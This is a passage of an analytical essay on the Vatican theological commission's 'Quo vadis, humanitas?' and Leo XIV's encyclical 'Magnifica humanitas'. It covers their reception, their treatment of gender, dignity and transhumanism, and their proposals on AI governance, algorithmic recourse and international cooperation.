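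Francis DeBernardo of New Ways Ministry, which supports LGBTQ+ Catholics, praised that declaration's "wonderful rationale" for respecting everyone, but said it failed to apply the principle to "gender-diverse people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nicolete Burbach of the London Jesuit Centre said the Vatican still failed to engage with queer and feminist approaches to the body (Africanews, 2024). In "Quo vadis, humanitas?", nn. 117 and 136 do not engage with these approaches either. Their notes cite popes and Vatican texts, but no transgender people or scholars who disagree.

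In comments published by The Catholic Herald (2026), the moral theologian David Cloutier defended *Dignitas infinita* as consistent. On this view, the Church opposes abortion, euthanasia and transgender surgery for one reason, that people must respect the life and body they have received. The commission can add that sex differs from language or nationality because every human life has come from a man and a woman. If people could choose their sex, it would also no longer be one of the tensions that the commission wants them to live with.

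But the pair of man and woman doesn't fit Guardini's pattern as well as the others do. Every person has a body and a spirit, and is both an individual and a member of some community, but according to the commission, nobody is both a man and a woman. This tension therefore exists between people, so a man who feels at odds with his body has no second pole within himself to balance.

The commission's account of the gift also has a gap. Many transgender people say they discovered their identity rather than chose it, often after years of trying to get rid of it, so they could describe it as something given, in the commission's own terms. The theologians would reply that the body is the gift everyone can see, and that feelings can be mistaken (n. 113). Yet they accept surgery for people whose genitals are abnormal at birth (note 129), so they don't hold that people must keep the exact body they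 received. They appeal to what a male or female body ought to be, which their critics dispute. America's *Roundtable* (2024) described the Vatican and academics as "talking past each other" on gender, and the commission did little to change that two years later.

### What is left without God?

Much of the positive case describes ordinary experience, which people who don't believe in God can test against their own. They will find the most to agree with in the commission's writing on dependence. The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha had severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that people are equal because each is "some mother's child". Someone had to work to keep each of us alive. Her argument doesn't rely on belief in God, and it supports the commission's claim that people become independent only because they could first depend on someone (n. 88).

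The theologians complain that modern culture forgets that people "are born" (n. 86). The political philosopher Hannah Arendt had made birth central to her account of freedom in *The Human Condition* (1958), where she argued that people can start something new because each of them was once a newcomer. An atheist can agree that nobody made himself, but can less easily agree that life is a gift, since a gift usually requires a giver. Parents who wanted the child can be the giver. The theologians hold that a child whose parents didn't want her is still wanted, because God thought of her before anyone else did (n. 100).

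Good evidence supports the claim that people need recognition. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages around 1990. In 2017 they reported that those who had spent more than six months in the orphanages had many more lasting social and attention problems as young adults than those who had left sooner. The orphanages also lacked food and stimulation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of love. But it fits the commission's view that children become themselves through people who care for them (n. 110).

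The word "unconditional" is difficult for non-believers because human recognition is unreliable, and the children in those orphanages received very little of it. If being loved gave people their worth, those children would have had less worth than others. The theologians avoid this conclusion because they believe that God's love never fails. Non-believers have to say that the children needed love but would have mattered just as much without it, and find another reason why they mattered.

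Immanuel Kant held that people have a dignity "above all price" because they can reason about how they ought to act. Newborn babies can't do that yet, and some people never will. Others appeal to the capacity to suffer. Babies have it, but so do many animals, so it can't support the special human rank that the commission defends. Many secular people start, without a proof, from the conviction that every human being counts equally. The commission's own foundation depends on faith too, but believers can at least say that God values each person even when nobody else does.

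## How was the document received, and what did the papal encyclical take from it?

Catholic news outlets reported on "Quo vadis, humanitas?" as soon as it appeared, but it attracted little attention elsewhere. Less than twelve weeks later, Leo XIV released *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical that covers many of the same subjects and carries much more authority. The two texts share a good deal, but most of what they share comes from earlier popes whom both quote.

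### What reporters picked out

Journalists who had a day or two to summarise the document's 164 paragraphs wrote quite different stories. On 4 March, the conservative Catholic site InfoVaticana emphasised human greatness and fragility and the dignity of the person. The Italian Catholic agency SIR wrote about risks to dignity, identity and social justice. For OSV News, Mares led with the danger that a "virtual God" would replace the living one. Piro, writing for the Vatican's own news service, chose a more hopeful headline, that humanity's future lies in relationship, not in technology.

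The National Catholic Register led with the idea that human life is a vocation and the need for responsibility to keep up with technology. CathNews (2026), an Australian site, opened in nearly the same words and credited EWTN News, which belongs to the same American Catholic network as the Register. Readers of both outlets therefore got one journalist's reading of the document.

It was a good reading, since vocation is the theologians' central idea, while the "virtual God" comes from a single paragraph. But reporters attributed some of Pope Francis's words to the commission, including those on vocation and on loneliness online. The line about responsibility comes from the conclusion (n. 159).

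None of these headlines mentioned transhumanism or posthumanism, so readers who saw only the headlines would have taken the document for a general warning about machines.

### Scholars, other churches and technologists

Few scholars had published careful readings of the document by the end of 2026. In an April article for the blog of the Alphonsian Academy, a school of moral theology in Rome, Martín Carbajo-Núñez (2026) connected it with Francis's teaching on the environment. He starts from the statement in *Laudato si'* that there can be no ecology without "an adequate anthropology". On this view, people who misunderstand what a human being is will also mistreat the earth, so the commission's study of human identity is useful to environmentalists too.

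The connection is fair, because the theologians say that human life can't be understood or sustained without other creatures (n. 19). But Carbajo-Núñez gives the environment more prominence than they do. They discuss it at length in only one paragraph (n. 34) and are much more worried about people who want to redesign themselves.

Kevin Gallagher's essay in Commonweal was more critical, and LifeSiteNews attacked the phrase "infinite dignity". All these writers are Catholics or work for Catholic publications, so they mostly debated how well the commission had expressed beliefs they share with it.

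Other churches seem to have said little. The Middle East Council of Churches, which brings together Orthodox, Protestant and Catholic churches, republished Piro's report, but that shows only that its staff thought the news worth sharing. Orthodox theologians would have had something to contribute, because divinisation, which the commission offers as the true alternative to transhumanism, is more central to their tradition than to Western Catholicism. They might have asked why it appears mainly at the beginning and end of the text.

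No leading transhumanist or posthumanist and no large AI company appears to have answered the document either. The English translation came late, and a commission of theologians has little authority even among Catholics. Companies also had little to respond to, because the theologians hardly ask them for anything.

### What the theologians ask for

The International Theological Commission makes its practical requests in a few paragraphs scattered through the document. The most specific is that societies guarantee every family "the social and economic conditions" to welcome children and help them grow, instead of planning a being that has outgrown childhood (n. 89).

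The commission doesn't say which conditions it means, and the choice matters because it wants both to help existing children and to see more births. Since 2016, Poland has paid parents a monthly allowance for their children. Child poverty fell in the early years, but Polish women now have fewer children on average than before the payments began. A government that wanted to help existing children might copy the policy, while one that wanted more births would probably look for something else, such as cheaper housing.

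In n. 94, the commission asks for international institutions that are "sufficiently authoritative and just" to reconcile the good of each people with the good of humanity. It has land, water and air in mind rather than AI, and in the next paragraph it adds banks and the monetary system. Popes have made similar requests for decades. John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach in 1963, and Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority" in 2009, a bolder proposal than the commission's.

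Institutions of this kind can work when governments agree on the details. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments have phased out almost all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty lists the chemicals, sets dates for ending their production, restricts trade with countries that don't join and pays poorer countries to switch. The commission gives no such details for any of its "common goods".

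Its silence on AI is more surprising, because Francis had already urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. The theologians do ask who is qualified to decide "the destiny of all" (n. 95), but they ask it about international organisations and the Church. It is a good question to ask about the companies racing to build AGI.

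"Quo vadis, humanitas?" asks people in economic, academic, artistic, cultural and political life to cooperate across disciplines (n. 158). It calls on theologians to learn from the sciences and the arts so that theology can affect how people live, especially in schools. The request is sensible. The sub-commission named no outside experts, and some of its mistakes about AI suggest that outside help would have been useful. But the document proposes no institute, meeting or programme of research.

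The commission is vaguest about responsibility. It writes that scientific and technological development "must be accompanied by a corresponding growth in responsibility" (n. 159), but doesn't say whose responsibility should grow, so a company could agree with the sentence without changing anything. An engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw, a manager who decides to release the product anyway and a minister who could forbid the release have different duties.

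*Quo vadis, humanitas?* calls on Christians to watch "as humble sentinels" for the effects of new developments on the weakest people, and to respond with words and generous action (n. 164). A parish could, for example, help old people who can't use an online benefits system.

The commission can fairly reply that it was writing theology, since it calls its proposal "theological and pastoral" (n. 18) and theologians have no special knowledge of how to write a treaty. But it also warns of risks to the existence of the human family as we know it (n. 159), and readers who believe that warning will want to know what to do.

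### The encyclical of May 2026

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The release fell on the feast of Mary, Mother of the Church, according to The Pillar's (2026) guide for readers, *'Magnifica humanitas'*. Wikipedia's article on the encyclical says that Leo presented it in person, a task most popes have left to cardinals, and that the experts who attended included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. No AI company had paid the commission's document similar attention, though Olah's presence doesn't mean that Anthropic accepts what the pope wrote.

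The subtitle gives the purpose as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo opens with a choice between two biblical building projects, which offers two possible answers to the commission's question of where humanity is going. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes the choice as one between a new Tower of Babel and a holy city where God and humanity live together. In the Book of Genesis, the builders of Babel want to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, families return to a ruined Jerusalem and each repairs a stretch of the wall, often the part opposite their own house.

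The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reports that the text has 245 numbered paragraphs. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Encyclical Letter* lists an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion.

| Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|
| One | How Catholic social doctrine developed from Leo XIII to the present |
| Two | Its foundations and principles, including human rights and the common good |
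| Three | Digital power, AI, transhumanism and posthumanism |
| Four | Truth, education, work and freedom |
| Five | War, weapons, diplomacy and peace |

InfoVaticana's *The thematic dispersion of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) praises the encyclical's images of Babel and Jerusalem, which promised a unifying thread, but complains that Leo then took up too many subjects. The complaint has some force, because a reader who came for AI will also find sections on unemployment and the crisis of multilateralism, and may lose sight of what connects them.

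AI affects schools, jobs and weapons, so an encyclical only about chatbots would have left out uses that can kill people. Leo also justifies the breadth by arguing that the principles of social doctrine should be "considered collectively", so that people can see how they complement each other (n. 46). "Quo vadis, humanitas?" is more unified because it keeps returning to the question of what a human being is, but it gives readers much less guidance on what to do.

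### Two histories of the same popes

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" and the encyclical both summarize what popes have taught since the Second Vatican Council, and their summaries overlap. In the Vatican's English text, Leo praises *Gaudium et spes* for interpreting historical change in the light of the Gospel and human expertise (n. 34), the method the commission adopted for its anniversary study. He takes from Paul VI the idea that development concerns "each person and the whole person" (n. 35), which the commission had also made its standard. Both texts also use Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm.

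*Quo vadis, humanitas?* draws on John Paul II and Benedict XVI mainly for what they wrote about human beings and their tools, while Leo draws on them for what they wrote about institutions. From John Paul II he takes the view that fair wages are the concrete test of whether an economic system is just (n. 37), and the demand that economic mechanisms run by the strongest countries face ethical as well as technical scrutiny (n. 38). From Benedict he takes the observation that mobile capital has weakened governments (n. 40).

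This affects what each text can recommend. Someone who believes that the main danger is a false idea of the human person will want better education and theology, and will also want laws if they believe that a few firms have become too powerful for governments to control. Leo believes both, and he writes that the Gospel must be allowed to judge economic and political structures and that Christians can't be content with "a theoretical proclamation of peace" while people remain excluded (n. 36).

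### The "more than human"

The encyclical's third chapter, where Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, most closely resembles "Quo vadis, humanitas?". The headings in the encyclical's table of contents roughly follow the earlier document's line of argument.

| Point | International Theological Commission | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Every chapter | One part of the third chapter |
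| What the movements do | They supply the ideas and stories behind popular visions of the future (n. 54) | They are "underlying narratives" |
| Human limits | People should accept both their greatness and their fragility (n. 1) | "The limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person" |
| Going beyond the human | Through God's grace, not technique (n. 24) | Grace is "the authentic 'more than human'" |
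| Final contrast | Divinisation against self-deification (n. 161) | "Two cities and two loves" |

Both documents start from the view that transhumanism and posthumanism matter as stories as well as theories. This is useful because many people who have never read Bostrom or Braidotti have heard that machines will soon make them obsolete. But it also means a document can criticise an attitude without showing that any particular philosopher holds it, and this weakened the commission's descriptions of the two movements.

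The two texts also agree on limits. The commission warns against exalting strength while ignoring weakness, and against giving in to every weakness and forgetting what people can do. Leo puts "limit" and "grandeur" in the same heading. Neither position conflicts with medicine. A surgeon who restores a patient's sight uses human greatness to relieve human fragility, but still has to accept that the patient will one day die.

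*Quo vadis, humanitas?* and Leo's encyclical both quote Francis's statement that we become "fully human when we become more than human", from *Evangelii gaudium*, his 2013 text on preaching the Gospel. Because of this shared source, Leo's use of "more than human" doesn't show that he borrowed it from the theologians, although the phrase is the key to their argument in n. 24.

The two documents end with different images. The commission contrasts divinisation with self-deification, while Leo, a member of the Augustinian order, turns to Augustine's *City of God*, written after the sack of Rome in 410. Augustine described an earthly city, built by people who love themselves to the point of despising God, and a city of God, built by people who love God to the point of despising themselves. The two populations live mixed together until the end of history, so nobody can identify the earthly city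 with a particular company or government.

Augustine's image suits an encyclical about society better than the commission's does, since a city has laws, workers and rulers. It also connects the argument about transhumanism with the choice between Babel and Jerusalem. A person might want to live to 150 in order to finish raising a disabled child, or to stay in power. Augustine would have traced the two wishes to different loves.

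Leo approved the commission's document in February, three months before he signed the encyclical, so he could have used it. But similarities between the two are weak evidence that he did, because both draw on *Gaudium et spes*, Paul VI, Benedict and Francis. The document didn't give Leo the subject of AI, since he had announced his interest in it in May 2025, and The Pillar reports that commentators expected from then on that it would be a subject of his first major teaching document. The commission's work may still have sharpened his treatment of transhumanism.

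The encyclical's clearer predecessor is *Antiqua et nova*, the 2025 note on AI. A Catholic Outlook commentary describes *Magnifica humanitas* as a leap from that note in scope and authority. The note had already warned against lethal autonomous weapons and asked for decisions about regulation to be shared among several levels of society. On these points Leo was continuing work that others in the Vatican had begun, but neither point appears in the commission's document.

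### Patents, algorithms and the right to appeal

Leo's largest addition to the commission's document is on governance. In n. 67 of the encyclical, he applies the "universal destination of goods" to patents, algorithms and data. This principle is the Catholic teaching that God made the earth's resources for everyone. It allows private property but gives owners an obligation, which John Paul II called a "social mortgage". In 1999, John Paul said this mortgage must also apply to intellectual property and knowledge, so Leo was extending an existing teaching to the assets of AI companies.

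In one respect, the principle fits algorithms better than land, because a company that shares a program still has it, while a farmer who gives away half his land can grow only half as much. For example, Google DeepMind has put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online for free, and a biologist in Nairobi can use them without taking anything from one in London.

The principle is harder to apply in other respects. Patents already require inventors to publish how something works, and in return inventors can stop others from using it, usually for 20 years. Many algorithms are instead trade secrets, which a company can keep forever. If governments forced companies to share everything, investors would have less reason to pay for the research. Some capable models would also be dangerous in the hands of criminals, and a company can't recall a model once people have copied it.

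Data raise a different problem because a hospital record concerns a particular patient, who might want others to benefit from what doctors learn but not want strangers to read about her illness. UK Biobank, which holds health information on half a million volunteers, removes names before letting approved researchers study it. Arrangements like this are probably the best model for data that should benefit everyone, since "meant for all" can't sensibly mean that anyone may read them.

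Leo also calls for independent checks on these systems and for ways to seek recourse (nn. 71-72). The commission had voiced doubts about automated decisions (n. 40) but offered no remedy. If a bank's software refuses a woman a mortgage, for example, recourse lets her have someone reconsider her case, while an independent check can show whether the software wrongly refuses thousands of people like her.

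Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why people need both. From 2015, the government used an automated system that compared welfare payments with average annual income, and it demanded money from people whose earnings had merely varied during the year. The software did simple arithmetic and was far less sophisticated than modern AI, but more than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. Recourse helped the people who appealed and won, but it didn't stop the scheme. Members of the appeals tribunal found as early as 2017 that the method had no legal basis, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, the government didn't challenge them, and the demands continued until late 2019.

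European law already contains part of what Leo asks for. Under the EU's data protection rules, in force since 2018, people can demand that a human review certain decisions made by a computer alone, and can contest the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Without that ruling, a bank could have argued that the rules didn't apply because a clerk had formally made the decision.

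Such rights do little for someone who doesn't know that software was involved or doesn't have time to appeal. Leo's principles are a good start, but governments would still have to decide who appoints the checkers, who pays them and what they may inspect. A checker whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

### What the Vatican did next

The Vatican had some experience of persuading technology companies before 2026. In 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life had promoted. The signatories promised transparency, inclusion and respect for privacy, but nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise. After the encyclical, the Vatican continued to rely mainly on persuasion.

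In September 2026, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called for international cooperation on AI. This filled a gap in the commission's document, whose call for strong international institutions hadn't mentioned AI. The Vatican is well placed to make this appeal because it has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and permanent observer status at the United Nations. It also builds no AI systems, so it has no commercial interest in the outcome. But it can't vote in the General Assembly and has little to offer a reluctant government in return for signing a treaty.

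In October, Leo gave advice to AI scientists. A pope has no authority over a laboratory, but researchers can refuse to work on a project or warn the public about it, and companies find experienced researchers hard to replace. An appeal to individual conscience may therefore have more effect in this industry than in most.

The Vatican also has a commission on AI, separate from the International Theological Commission, under Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Canadian Jesuit. Czerny heads the Vatican department for human development, which also deals with migration, poverty and the environment, so choosing him places AI among the Church's social concerns as well as its doctrinal ones. If his commission brings in engineers, economists and people harmed by automated decisions, it could do the interdisciplinary work that the theologians asked for in n. 158.
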